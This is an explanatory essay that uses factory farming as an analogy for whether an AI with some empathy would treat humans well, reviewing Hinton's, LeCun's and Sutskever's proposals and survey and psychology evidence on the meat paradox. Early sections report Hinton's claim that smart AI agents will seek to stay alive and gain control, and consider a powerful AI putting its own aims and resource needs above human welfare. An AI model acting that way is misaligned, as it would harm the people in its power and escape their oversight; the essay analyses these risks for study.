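# Factory farming as an analogy for how an AI with some empathy might treat humans

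## The argument and what it is meant to show

Factory farming means raising animals indoors at high density, with producers choosing breeds, feed and housing to minimize the cost per unit of meat, eggs or milk. Most people who buy these products say they care about animals. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see this as a warning. If people can feel for animals and still farm them this way, an AI far more powerful than humans might feel something for humans and still put its other aims first.

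The warning is about an AI with some real empathy for people, and the question is how much that empathy would protect them. More familiar warnings about AI involve a machine that is indifferent to people or hates them.

Empathy here means being moved by another being's feelings, so that its suffering is unpleasant to oneself. Concern means the weight an agent gives to another's welfare when it chooses, regardless of what it feels. A person can have a lot of empathy and very little concern, like someone who can't sit through a film of a slaughterhouse but buys the cheapest chicken an hour later. An official who feels nothing for hens can still show concern by drafting the law that gets them out of cages.

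Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In *AI alignment to humans will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to animals*, a debate among people interested in effective altruism, one contributor describes it as serving the goals of the user and the creators, and adds that ending factory farming is a separate matter. An aligned AI could run chicken sheds very efficiently if its owners wanted that. An AI with empathy could still fail to be aligned, because feeling for people doesn't guarantee doing what they intend.

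### The argument in steps

Here, "the stronger party" means the agent that can decide the other's fate, and "the weaker party" means the other agent. The argument is as follows.

1. Humans have real empathy for animals.
2. Humans hold power over the animals they farm.
3. Humans nevertheless run factory farms, in which animals suffer badly and in very large numbers.
4. So empathy in the stronger party does not guarantee decent treatment of the weaker party.
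5. So an AI's empathy for humans would not guarantee decent treatment of humans.

The second premise needs little defence, because farmers decide when the animals are born, what they eat and when they die. For the first, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cites a survey in which over 75% of respondents across 14 countries said farm animals' welfare mattered to them. For the third, it estimates that factory farms hold more than a dozen animals for every living human.

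The last step does not quite follow from the premises. Empathy might fail to protect others in general and still do so reliably in some special class of agents, just as eagles can fly even though some birds cannot. AIs might belong to that class. If the premises are true, they show that empathy by itself does not guarantee protection. Anyone who expects that guarantee from an AI has to point to something else about that AI.

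### A counterexample or a forecast

People draw two conclusions of very different strength from these steps.

On the weak reading, factory farming is a counterexample to the claim that a stronger party with empathy will always treat a weaker party decently. One clear exception is enough to refute that claim, but factory farming counts as one only if three conditions hold. People's empathy for animals must be real, and not just something they profess in surveys. The people who feel it must also be the people who keep the farms going, by running them, paying for them or voting to leave them alone. And the treatment must be bad by a standard that people would apply to their own case. This reading works without a theory of why empathy failed, and without assuming that AIs resemble people.

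The argument includes no probabilities. A designer can accept all of it and reply that the AI will have more empathy than people have for chickens, or a better kind. That reply is fair, but the designer then has to say how much more empathy, of what kind, and how anyone would check.

The strong reading is a forecast that an AI with empathy for humans would probably treat them badly. Nobody has yet observed how such an AI treats humans, so the forecast has to rest on shared causes rather than a shared outcome. If a patient dies on a drug because of a rare allergy, the doctor learns little about the next patient until she knows whether that patient has the allergy too. Defending the strong reading therefore requires explaining what stops human empathy from protecting farmed animals and giving reasons to expect the same thing in an AI.

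The strength of the analogy depends heavily on which causes of factory farming matter most. Open Philanthropy attributes the abuse to convenience and money, and the public's toleration of it to ignorance and apathy. Ignorance would carry over badly, because a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than humans at nearly every task, would almost certainly notice how the humans in its power were living. Money carries over better, at least in outline, because an AI with large projects of its own could also have uses for the land, energy and materials on which people depend. The strong reading therefore loses most of its support if ignorance is the main cause in the human case, but keeps a good part of it if competing interests are.

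The forecast also holds only if the AI's aims conflict with human welfare, as producing cheap meat conflicts with the welfare of chickens, and if nothing else protects humans where the AI's empathy falls short. Anyone defending the forecast must also explain why farmed animals are the right comparison, given that many people who eat them are devoted to their dogs.

### Earlier forms of the comparison

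The comparison predates computers and was first used to reassure. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a partly satirical letter published in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, the writer Samuel Butler predicted that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought this might leave people better off. He wrote that people on the whole treated their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, that eating meat had added more to animals' happiness than it had taken away, and that machines would probably treat people kindly too.

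Butler based his inference more on dependence than on kindness. Machines needed people to build, feed and repair them, so they had reason not to ruin people, just as people had reason not to ruin the livestock they needed. He allowed that this might change if machines became able to reproduce, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he reused the passage about kind treatment almost word for word but attributed the view to complacent people, and the novel describes their readiness to accept such a future as the danger.

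Butler wrote before factory farming existed. Later authors kept his inference from animals to humans but replaced his premise about how well the animals live. The historian Yuval Noah Harari did this in *Homo Deus*, a book about the future of humanity. He advised readers who want to know how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary people to look at how people treat animals. He granted that the analogy was imperfect but thought it the best model anyone could observe. The blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) quotes his suggestion that people had begun to worry about so-called lower life forms perhaps because they were about to become one. The Financial Times' review of the book, *Planet of the Apps* (2016), reduced the worry to whether computers will one day treat us as we treat chickens. This version of the argument depends on differences in power and intelligence, so it would work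 equally well if humans had no feeling for animals at all.

Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI, included human affection for animals in his version of the comparison. In conversations with the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei, he said that humans love animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway between two cities. He expected the same relationship by default between humans and AIs that act autonomously and on their own behalf. The conversations took place between 2016 and 2019, according to the Guardian's description, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation. Farming is a harder case than the highway because the animals are the product, whereas the harm from building a road is a side effect.

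Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, have debated a version of the argument in which people should stop eating animals because an AI would treat people as people treat animals. One participant objected that "other animals" is an arbitrary category for an AI to care about, since it could just as well sort beings by whether they can do mathematics. The same participant added that designers who could make an AI care about suffering could simply make it care about humans, so human diets would not matter. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would take its morals from our conduct. The five-step argument does not depend on that idea, because it uses the farms as evidence about empathy, whether or not the AI knows about them. But the objection assumes that making an AI care about humans would be enough to make it treat them well, and three prominent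 AI researchers have made proposals that come close to assuming the same thing.

### The proposals at which the argument aims

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and did much of the early work on artificial neural networks, reached his proposal through the animal comparison. In a June 2025 interview, The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he told the host, Steven Bartlett, that anyone who wants to know what life is like below the top intelligence should ask a chicken. Bartlett thought of his French bulldog and asked whether humans would need to find a way to stop their owner from wiping them out. Hinton answered with the one case he knew in which the less intelligent party is in control, a baby and its mother. He said that evolution put a lot of work into this arrangement and that the mother cannot bear the sound of the baby crying. Bartlett objected that this isn't true of all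 mothers, and Hinton agreed, adding that bad things happen when it isn't.

Hinton turned the example into a recommendation in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He concluded that humans cannot expect to stay in charge by dominating it, and that developers should instead give it maternal instincts. He argued that most AIs with such instincts would not want to remove them, even if they could rewrite themselves, because they would not want humans to die. In an interview relayed by Crest Africa, he said, "We need to make them have empathy toward us."

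Hinton has continued to promote the idea in 2026. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting AI mothers rather than AI assistants, because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports that he told a conference in Toronto that AIs must care more about us than about themselves, and that he called the proposal the best he could do so far.

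These formulations differ in how much concern they require of an AI. People have some empathy for hens, but hardly anybody cares more about a hen than about themselves. Factory farming is therefore good evidence that empathy toward us would not be enough. It is only weak evidence against relying on an AI that cares more about us than about itself, where the difficulty is whether anyone can build one. Hinton told Bartlett that he did not know, that it might be hopeless, and that it would be crazy not to try.

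Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own long-standing plan. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his post, which says developers should hardwire an AI's architecture so that it can act only towards objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. LeCun calls this objective-driven AI and had already lectured on it at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*). His two main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. He would add many low-level rules under these, such as one, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

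An earlier paper of LeCun's explains how a built-in drive would work. One module of the system computes an "intrinsic cost" for the present or predicted state of the world, and the agent acts to keep that cost low over the long run. Designers would wire the basic drives into this module. A passage quoted in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, lists some of them. The agent might feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans, which would motivate empathy, and also when it stands upright, has a full supply of energy or meets a new situation. If the module adds these drives together, a large enough gain on the others could outweigh empathy, which is roughly what the critic says happens when people buy meat. LeCun's other guardrail partly answers this, because an AI that must also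 submit to humans does not depend on empathy alone to behave well. The weak reading of the argument does not challenge that part of his plan.

LeCun also cites how people treat animals, and finds hope in it. He observes that evolution gave us parental instincts, and that as a side effect people protect and befriend helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. The observation is true, but the critic of empathy would stress that people do eat some of the kinds of animals they befriend.

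Sutskever's recent proposal relies most openly on human feeling for animals. In a November 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how his company, SSI, planned to make very powerful AI go well. He answered in part that companies have fixed on building an AI that improves itself, and that it would be better to build one "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than building an AI that cares about human life alone, because the AI would itself be sentient. As support he mentioned mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another perform the same act, and human empathy for animals. One might argue that this empathy is "not big enough, but it exists", he said. He thought it emerges because we model others with the same circuit we use to model ourselves, since that is the most efficient way to do it.

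This time, Sutskever cited animals to show that care can cross the boundary between species without anyone designing it to, not as a warning. Even a small amount of empathy is enough to show this. For the humans who would have to live under such an AI, however, what matters is how much empathy it has.

Patel also objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, trillions or quadrillions of them, so an AI that cared about sentient life would care mostly about other AIs. Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best. He wanted it on a short list of ideas for companies to consider, and thought that things could go well for quite some time if the first several very powerful systems had this kind of care. But he also said that people might not like what a sufficiently powerful system did if it cared for sentient life in a very single-minded way, and that capping the power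 of the strongest AI would help, though he was not sure how to do it.

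## How much people care about farmed animals, and how they treat them

The argument depends on people treating farmed animals badly while still feeling something for them. Plenty of evidence shows the bad treatment, but the evidence that people care comes largely from surveys, where respondents can sound kind without giving anything up.

### How many animals live in factory farms

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, roughly eleven for every person alive. Most were chickens. The count comes from United Nations data compiled by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, in *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The total grew by about 1.85% over the previous year, roughly twice as fast as the human population.

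Fish are harder to count because governments report them by weight, so researchers divide the tonnage of each species by the average weight of one fish. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that 130 billion farmed fish were killed in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or ice slurry without being stunned first. Fishing boats catch many more, between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion a year from 2000 to 2019 according to Faunalytics' *Wild Fishes Are Caught By The Trillions Every Year*. Those fish lived free until they were caught, so the comparison with factory farming doesn't include them.

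No government keeps a register of factory farms. The nearest official category in the United States is the "concentrated animal feeding operation", a farm that confines a large number of animals for at least 45 days a year. *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (Our World in Data, 2023) points out that this definition leaves out floor area, so it does not measure crowding directly.

Anthis (2024), in *US Factory Farming Estimates*, applied this category to the 2022 agricultural census and concluded that 99% of US farmed animals live in factory farms. The census records how many animals a farm has but not how they live, so Anthis used farm size as a stand-in for conditions. The accompanying spreadsheet, *US Factory Farming Estimates (Animals Alive at Present)* (2024), counts every farm in the regulator's large and medium classes as a factory farm, along with the biggest three quarters of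 small bird farms and the biggest half of small mammal farms. Those two fractions are guesses.

| Animal | Share in factory farms | Smallest farm included | Share on the very largest farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | over 99.9% | 9,375 sold a year | 78% (500,000 or more sold a year) |
| Laying hens | 98.3% | 2,250 birds | 75% (100,000 or more birds) |
| Pigs | 98.6% | 563 pigs | 75% (5,000 or more pigs) |
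| Cattle | 74.9% | 188 cattle | 23% (5,000 or more cattle) |

The guesses make little difference for chickens, since counting only farms that sell at least 200,000 birds a year would still give 97%. They matter a good deal for cattle, because counting only herds of 500 or more would lower the share from 75% to 58%.

The worldwide figure is much less certain. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, estimate that 74% of farmed land animals are in factory farms, about 23 billion of the 31 billion alive at any one time. They started from percentages that the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, had published in 2012 without explaining its method. They thought one of these, 43% for eggs, was probably a misprint, so in their spreadsheet, *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates (Animals Alive at Present)* (2019), they replaced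 it with 97.5%, based on industry data on hens in cages and barns. They assumed that factory farms had accounted for 80% of the growth in most kinds of livestock since 2012. They also assumed that virtually all farmed fish live in factory conditions, and including fish raises the overall share to about 94%. Our World in Data considers three quarters a reasonable estimate for land animals, because it expects the world's share to be somewhat below the American one.

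### A meat chicken, a caged hen and a breeding sow

A chicken can live for many years, but producers slaughter most meat chickens within two months. Breeders have selected these birds for fast growth, and Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* identifies that growth itself as a source of significant pain. The birds live loose in sheds in very large flocks. The 7,406 largest US chicken farms each sell nearly a million birds a year on average. At any time, US farms hold about a fifth as many chickens as they sell in a year, so a farm of that size would have roughly 180,000 on site.

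A laying hen lives longer, usually in a cage. About 89% of the world's hens were caged in 2012, according to estimates collected by Anthis and Anthis. In the traditional battery cage, several hens share a bare wire enclosure too small for them to spread their wings. Three quarters of American laying hens belong to 347 farms, which average more than 840,000 birds each. Hatcheries kill the male chicks of laying breeds soon after they hatch because they will never lay eggs.

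Many breeding sows spend much or all of each pregnancy, which lasts nearly four months, in a gestation crate. This is a metal stall where a sow can stand up and lie down but not turn around. About 3,500 farms hold three quarters of all American pigs, averaging more than 15,000 pigs each.

Factory farming is a counterexample only if people also regard this treatment as bad, and most do when researchers describe it to them. In Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, about 84% of survey respondents found battery cages unacceptable and about 85% objected to killing newborn male chicks. According to Sentient Media, gestation crates and cramped barns were also among the most widely opposed practices, and opinion differed little by sex, income or party. These practices are routine, so respondents were objecting to how the industry normally operates rather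 than to a few cruel farmers.

### What people say they feel

*Attitudes des Européens à l’égard du bien-être animal* (2023), the European Commission's Special Eurobarometer 533, reports interviews with 26,376 people across all 27 EU countries in March 2023. According to the Commission's summary, published on the pig-farming website 3tres3 (2023), 84% believed that their country should protect the welfare of farmed animals better than it does now. Over 90% thought that farming should meet basic ethical requirements, such as enough space and food. The sample is excellent, but the questions are easy to agree with, since hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that pigs should go without enough food and water.

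The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social movements and the treatment of animals, asked Americans more pointed questions. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) reports the answers of 1,094 adults, whom the polling company Ipsos recruited to match the census. The percentages leave out people with no opinion. About 70% agreed with the statement "I have some discomfort with the way animals are used in the food industry", 87% thought that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, and 49% supported a ban on factory farming. A ban on slaughterhouses had 47% support, far more than Anthis had predicted.

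Later polls produced similar numbers. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that 74.6% of Americans reported discomfort in 2021. A 2018 Faunalytics survey, cited by Open Philanthropy, asked people in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia the question about pain, and between 62% and 79% agreed. These similar results make it unlikely that the first sample was a fluke. They can't show whether people meant what they said, because a question that leads people to give answers that make them look good will do so in every poll.

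### The belief that one's own meat is humane

In the 2017 poll, 75% of Americans who bought animal products and gave an opinion said the products usually came from humanely treated animals. Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019) compares that figure with the roughly 1% of US farmed animals that don't live on factory farms.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts people and the other counts animals. Someone who eats mainly beef is more likely to be right than someone who eats mainly chicken. The question also didn't mention factory farms. It gave enough space and good health as examples of humane treatment, and a respondent might believe that a large indoor farm provides both. Even so, most of these people must be wrong about the chicken and eggs they buy, unless they would call the conditions described above humane,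 which the survey on farming practices suggests they would not.

Although 75% of respondents said that the animals used for their own food are treated well, only 58% agreed that most farmed animals are. Some people evidently believe that their food comes from farms that treat animals better than most do.

This is a problem for the argument. A shopper who mistakenly thinks the hens are comfortable has not put her own interests above theirs, because she sees no suffering to empathize with. If everyone were in her position, factory farming would show only that empathy needs accurate information. But about a quarter of those who answered disagreed that their food usually came from humanely treated animals. They were still buying animal products, since the question had a separate option for people who eat none. They are the best candidates for the counterexample. Many of them were probably among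 the 70% who felt discomfort, although the published totals don't show how much the groups overlap.

### Measuring empathy instead of opinion

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people to choose between animals, so that neither answer makes them look kinder. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, did this online with photographs of 52 species, from chimpanzees to ticks, along with a few plants and a fungus. Each participant saw 22 random pairs. One group chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt "better able to understand", and the other chose which they would save first if both were in danger of death. After removing unreliable and incomplete responses and keeping only adults of European nationality, the researchers had data from 2,347 people.

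A species' score is the share of its pairings in which participants chose it. On the question about understanding feelings, scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12 and were steadily lower the longer ago a species' ancestors split from those of humans. The decline levelled off for species whose ancestors split off around 600 million years ago or earlier, including insects and snails. Scores on the question about whom to save followed much the same order, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two. Miralles and colleagues suggest that when people see features they share with an animal, such as a head and a face, they respond through the same mental processes they use with one another. In the review *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, Ragusa (2025) gives a similar explanation but adds that pets, children's stories and education also shape the preference.

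People probably feel least for the animals they farm in the largest numbers. Anthis and Anthis estimate that fish make up about 78% of all farmed animals and chickens about 17%, while cattle and pigs account for only about 1% each. This is partly an inference, because Miralles and colleagues left domestic species, including farmed chickens and pigs, out of their comparison, reasoning that breeders have probably shaped them to please us.

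Evolutionary distance cannot fully explain why people feel more empathy for some animals than others. Dogs, pigs and cattle all separated from the human line at the same point, so on this measure a pig should arouse as much empathy as a dog. Some other factor must lead people to keep dogs as pets and pigs in crates.

The study has two further limits. Its scores are relative, so a low score for an animal means only that people usually felt more for the alternative, not that they felt nothing for it. The choices were also hypothetical, though participants took them seriously, and several told the researchers, unprompted, that some had made them uncomfortable. What people ate was more strongly related to whom they would save than to whose feelings they thought they understood, which is what one would expect if empathy and concern can vary separately.

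### Whether the concern is mere talk

Sceptics can point out that some people who say they support banning slaughterhouses have not considered the consequences. Researchers at Oklahoma State University doubted the 47% support for a ban, so they repeated the question in 2018 and got the same result. They then asked supporters whether they had realised that without slaughterhouses they would have no meat. According to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, 27% said they had not. Removing these people cut support to 34%.

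In 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities tested support for the ban by describing it as a proposal before Congress and giving a short argument on each side. In a survey of 700 Americans, 20.4% were in favour, but only 7.9% were when the researchers also asked for reasons. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. A second survey of 2,698 people, who all had to give reasons, found 15.7% in favour and 67.7% against. On any of these figures, most of the apparent support for a ban disappears once people think about what it would involve.

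That shows more about people's views on bans than about their feelings for animals. Respondents had read an argument against the ban, which was that current practices were humane and that it was possible to prevent inhumane killing without closing slaughterhouses. Someone who cared a great deal about pigs could believe that and vote against the ban. In the 2017 poll, 97.5% of respondents had also agreed that eating animals is a personal choice. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, thought this was hard to reconcile with support for a ban, but people can believe it and still feel sorry for the animals.

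There is more reason to doubt what people say about money. In 2017, survey respondents said they would give an average of $5.97 out of a hypothetical $10 to a charity for farmed animals. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that around $400 million goes to reducing the harm from factory farming, or about five cents for each person in the world. A difference this large suggests that the answers mostly reflect a wish to look generous, although many people have never been asked to give to such a charity, and a windfall is easier to give away than wages. People offer less when asked about their own grocery bills. Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *CAWF National Polling Report 2026* describes a June 2026 poll of 2,050 British adults in which those willing to pay more for higher-welfare food most often chose an increase of no more than 5%.

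Some evidence is harder to explain as politeness. Animal cruelty is a crime in most countries and a felony in every US state, as Open Philanthropy notes, and legislators would have had little reason to introduce prison terms for it if nobody cared about animals. But these laws usually exempt farm animals, so they don't show that people feel much for chickens. Brain-imaging studies measure feeling more directly. According to a review, *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond*, vegetarians and members of animal protection groups show stronger empathic brain responses to animals than other people do. Volunteers can't produce that difference just by choosing the polite answer, though we can learn little from it about how much the average meat-eater feels. In other experiments, people rate an animal's mind lower when they are about to eat it, which suggests they are trying to avoid sympathy they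 would otherwise feel.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that people feel nothing for farmed animals. If they did, factory farming would be a case of plain indifference, and we could learn nothing from it about an AI with some empathy. The likelier weakness in the analogy is that the feeling is real but slight, especially for chickens and fish. Even then, factory farming is a counterexample to the claim that any real empathy is enough to ensure good treatment. Sutskever granted that human empathy for animals might not be big enough, and for chickens it evidently isn't.

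Pigs make a stronger case than chickens. People become attached to dogs, which are no more closely related to humans than pigs are, so they can clearly become attached to an animal that distantly related. If they care little about farmed pigs, this may be less because they can't than because something stops them from caring when the animal is food.

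## How people keep their empathy from affecting what they eat

Psychologists call the conflict between caring about animals and eating them the meat paradox. Most of them explain it with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their conduct clashes with their beliefs and try to remove the clash. Giving up meat would remove it, but few people do so. *Resolving the meat-paradox* (Bastian and Loughnan, 2017) puts the share of Americans who eat meat at around 97%. People who care about animals and still eat meat must deal with the conflict another way, either by preventing the discomfort or by weakening it once it comes.

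### Keeping the animal out of mind

A diner can order pork without saying "pig", and shops sell most meat in pieces that look nothing like an animal. Kunst and Hohle (2016), in *Meat eaters by dissociation*, tested whether such customs affect what people feel. They showed some participants a whole roast pig with its head on and others the same roast without the head. In other experiments, they added a photograph of the living animal to a meat advertisement, or changed "beef" and "pork" on a menu to "cow" and "pig". In general, people who were reminded of the animal felt more empathy or disgust and were less willing to eat the meat.

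These experiments measured what people said they would eat rather than what they ate. Disgust could also explain part of the result, because a pig's head on the table might put off a diner who felt no empathy for the pig.

Some people avoid information about food animals as well as the sight of them. In *Unpalatable truths*, Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) asked 311 British meat-eaters how committed they were to eating meat and how much they would rather not know about the sentience of food animals. The more committed people were, the more they tended to prefer not knowing, though the relationship was not strong (a correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

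To test whether people who love meat are just less interested in animals, the researchers also compared pigs with dogs. They asked 94 Americans and 335 Britons how interested they were in reading various scientific articles. The more committed meat-eaters were less interested in articles about how clever pigs are, but commitment made little difference to interest in articles about clever dogs or stupid pigs. In two further studies, committed meat-eaters were quicker to close internet pop-ups about the minds of food animals. A general lack of interest in animals would not produce this pattern. The studies can't show that wanting meat causes the avoidance, because researchers can't randomly assign how much people want meat.

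Someone who closes the pop-up avoids the unpleasant feeling, and the relief may make them more likely to do the same next time.

### Rating the animal's mind lower

A person who can't avoid thinking about the animal can still decide that it doesn't feel very much. Mind denial means rating an animal's capacity to think and feel lower because one eats it or is about to. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) tested for this by giving people either dried beef or dried nuts to eat and then asking them about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef affected the mental states they attributed to the cow only indirectly, through these other judgments.

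*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies with students at an Australian university. In the first, 71 students rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, including pain, fear, memory and planning. The researchers left eight vegetarians out of the analysis. The more mind the remaining students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42), the worse they expected to feel about eating it (0.77) and the more wrong they thought it would be (0.80). These results fit mind denial, but they also fit the opposite explanation, that empathy keeps people from eating animals they think have rich minds.

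The second study changed only what people knew about the animal. Each of 66 meat-eaters saw pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. They read that one animal would move to other paddocks and spend its time grazing, and that the other would go to an abattoir, where workers would kill and butcher it for supermarkets. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on average, and those of the animal going to the abattoir at 4.08.

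The third study has the best design. Of 128 students, eight left because they did not want to eat meat. The remaining 120 rated either a cow or a sheep, did an unrelated task, and then wrote an essay about how the other animal gets from the farm to the supermarket shelf, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Half expected to taste the meat they were writing about, and half expected an apple. While the experimenters went to fetch plates, the students rated the animal from the essay. Among those expecting an apple, the average rating was almost the same as the earlier one (4.40 before, 4.38 after). Among those expecting meat, it fell from 4.31 to 4.03. Both groups had thought about meat production in the same detail, so the prospect of eating the animal probably caused the drop.

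Bastian and colleagues also concluded that denying an animal's mind reduces discomfort, but their evidence for this is weaker. Students who lowered their ratings of the animal's mind more reported slightly less negative emotion (a correlation of −0.19). On average, the meat group did not feel significantly worse than the apple group. The researchers say they would expect this, because students in the meat group had a chance to deny the animal's mind before they reported their mood. They may be right, but they did not control how much each student denied, so the students who denied most may have differed in other ways from those who felt bad.

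### How well mind denial has held up

In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 meat-eaters recruited online in the United States. They published their methods and predictions before collecting data, which prevents researchers from adjusting the analysis to get the answer they want. The correlations were almost the same as before, at −0.45, 0.80 and 0.83. The text about slaughter again lowered the ratings, though by somewhat less. They did not repeat the third study, so their results add no direct evidence about expecting to eat meat or about discomfort.

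Possidónio and colleagues (2019) found no link between how edible people thought an animal was and how much mind they saw in it. Their study used mostly mammals and birds, so the original correlation may depend partly on including animals such as prawns and snails.

*Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) reports two experiments with American meat-eaters. Removing careless respondents left 311 of the 355 people recruited for the first experiment and 232 of the 251 recruited for the second. Participants first picked a meat dish to cook in the coming week. They then saw pictures of a cow or pig standing in a field and, separately, of an animal going through slaughter and processing. In the second experiment, some participants saw no picture of slaughter and only read that the animal in the field was about to die for meat.

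The table shows the effect of these reminders as Cohen's *d*, the fall in the average rating divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Study | People analysed | Reminder | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, second study | 66 | Text about slaughter | 0.40 |
| Jacobs and colleagues | 959 | Text about slaughter | 0.30 |
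| Tan and colleagues, first study | 311 | Text and picture of slaughter | 0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 117 | Text and picture of slaughter | 0.16 |
| Tan and colleagues, second study | 115 | Text about slaughter | 0.04 (not significant) |

The study in the last row failed to replicate the original result, even though it used a very similar reminder. Tan and colleagues also note that Kunst and Hohle found no effect on mind denial. Online participants who will never taste the dish may feel less conflict than students sitting in front of a plate of roast lamb, which could explain some of the difference.

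One flaw in the original second study turns out to be minor. The text about slaughter always came second, so ratings might have fallen simply because people were repeating the task. Jacobs and colleagues kept this order, but Tan and colleagues varied it in their first experiment and still found a fall. In the original third study, the apple group's ratings also barely fell the second time.

Mind denial is probably real but small. In the largest study, the average rating of mind fell from 4.81 to 4.66 on the seven-point scale. People who lower their rating of a cow's mind by that much have not convinced themselves that it feels nothing, and such a small change cannot keep factory farms in business by itself.

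It is also unclear whether people deny animals' minds because they care about animals. If mind denial relieves a conflict between liking animals and liking meat, people who feel most for animals should deny most. Tan and colleagues found no sign that compassionate people, or those with more empathy for animals, lowered their ratings more than others after the reminder. They tested over thirty traits in the first experiment, and seven appeared to affect how far ratings fell. They retested six of these in the second experiment, and none had a significant effect in the main analysis. People more committed to meat did deny more in the second experiment, as the theory predicts, but not in the first.

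### Classing the animal as food

People might underrate an animal's suffering even when they have nothing to feel guilty about. *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing of animals* (Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian, 2011) tested this by telling 80 Americans about an animal they were unlikely to eat, Bennett's tree kangaroo of Papua New Guinea. One group read only that it was common and bred quickly. A second read that storms often knock the animals out of trees and kill them. A third read that local people collect and cook the ones killed in storms, and a fourth read that local people hunt the animals for food.

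Bratanova and colleagues had eighty people in four groups read about tree kangaroos. The two groups who read about people cooking the animal thought it would suffer less if someone harmed it, whether people had hunted it or found it dead. Death in a storm did not lower the ratings unless someone ate the body. The researchers suggest that thinking of an animal as food draws attention to qualities like tenderness and flavour and away from its capacity to suffer. The effect on how much moral treatment people thought the animal deserved was weaker and fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the sample was small.

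If the result is right, a stronger party could misjudge how much a weaker one suffers just by habitually thinking of it as a resource. This could happen even if the stronger party had no discomfort to relieve.

Custom largely decides which animals count as food. Bastian and Loughnan point out that people eat dogs in parts of Korea and China, and that Europeans once widely regarded horses as food but now regard them as pets. Custom therefore helps to explain why so many people love dogs and eat pigs, which evolutionary distance could not explain. *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, by Leach, Sutton and colleagues, suggests that part of this difference comes from how people remember companion animals. In nine experiments with 3,162 people, meat-eaters' memories soon after reading about animals were biased towards making companion animals such as dogs more human-like, but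 showed no such bias for food animals such as pigs.

People can also accept that an animal they eat is intelligent without changing their view of whether eating it is acceptable. Leach, Piazza and colleagues describe an experiment in which Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told people that an animal was intelligent and inquisitive, or that it wasn't. One group was told about a pig and the other about a tapir, which they did not eat. Hearing that the animal was intelligent led people in both groups to see more mind in it, but it changed only the tapir group's view of whether farming and eating the animal was acceptable.

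### Justifying the practice

Meat-eaters who are asked to defend eating meat tend to say that it is natural, normal, necessary or nice. Piazza and colleagues (2015) asked around 300 people for three reasons why it is OK to eat meat. According to Bastian and Loughnan, 17–23% of the answers across two studies appealed to nature ("Humans are carnivores") and 10–12% to what is normal ("Society says it's okay"). The more strongly people held either belief, the more meat they said they ate.

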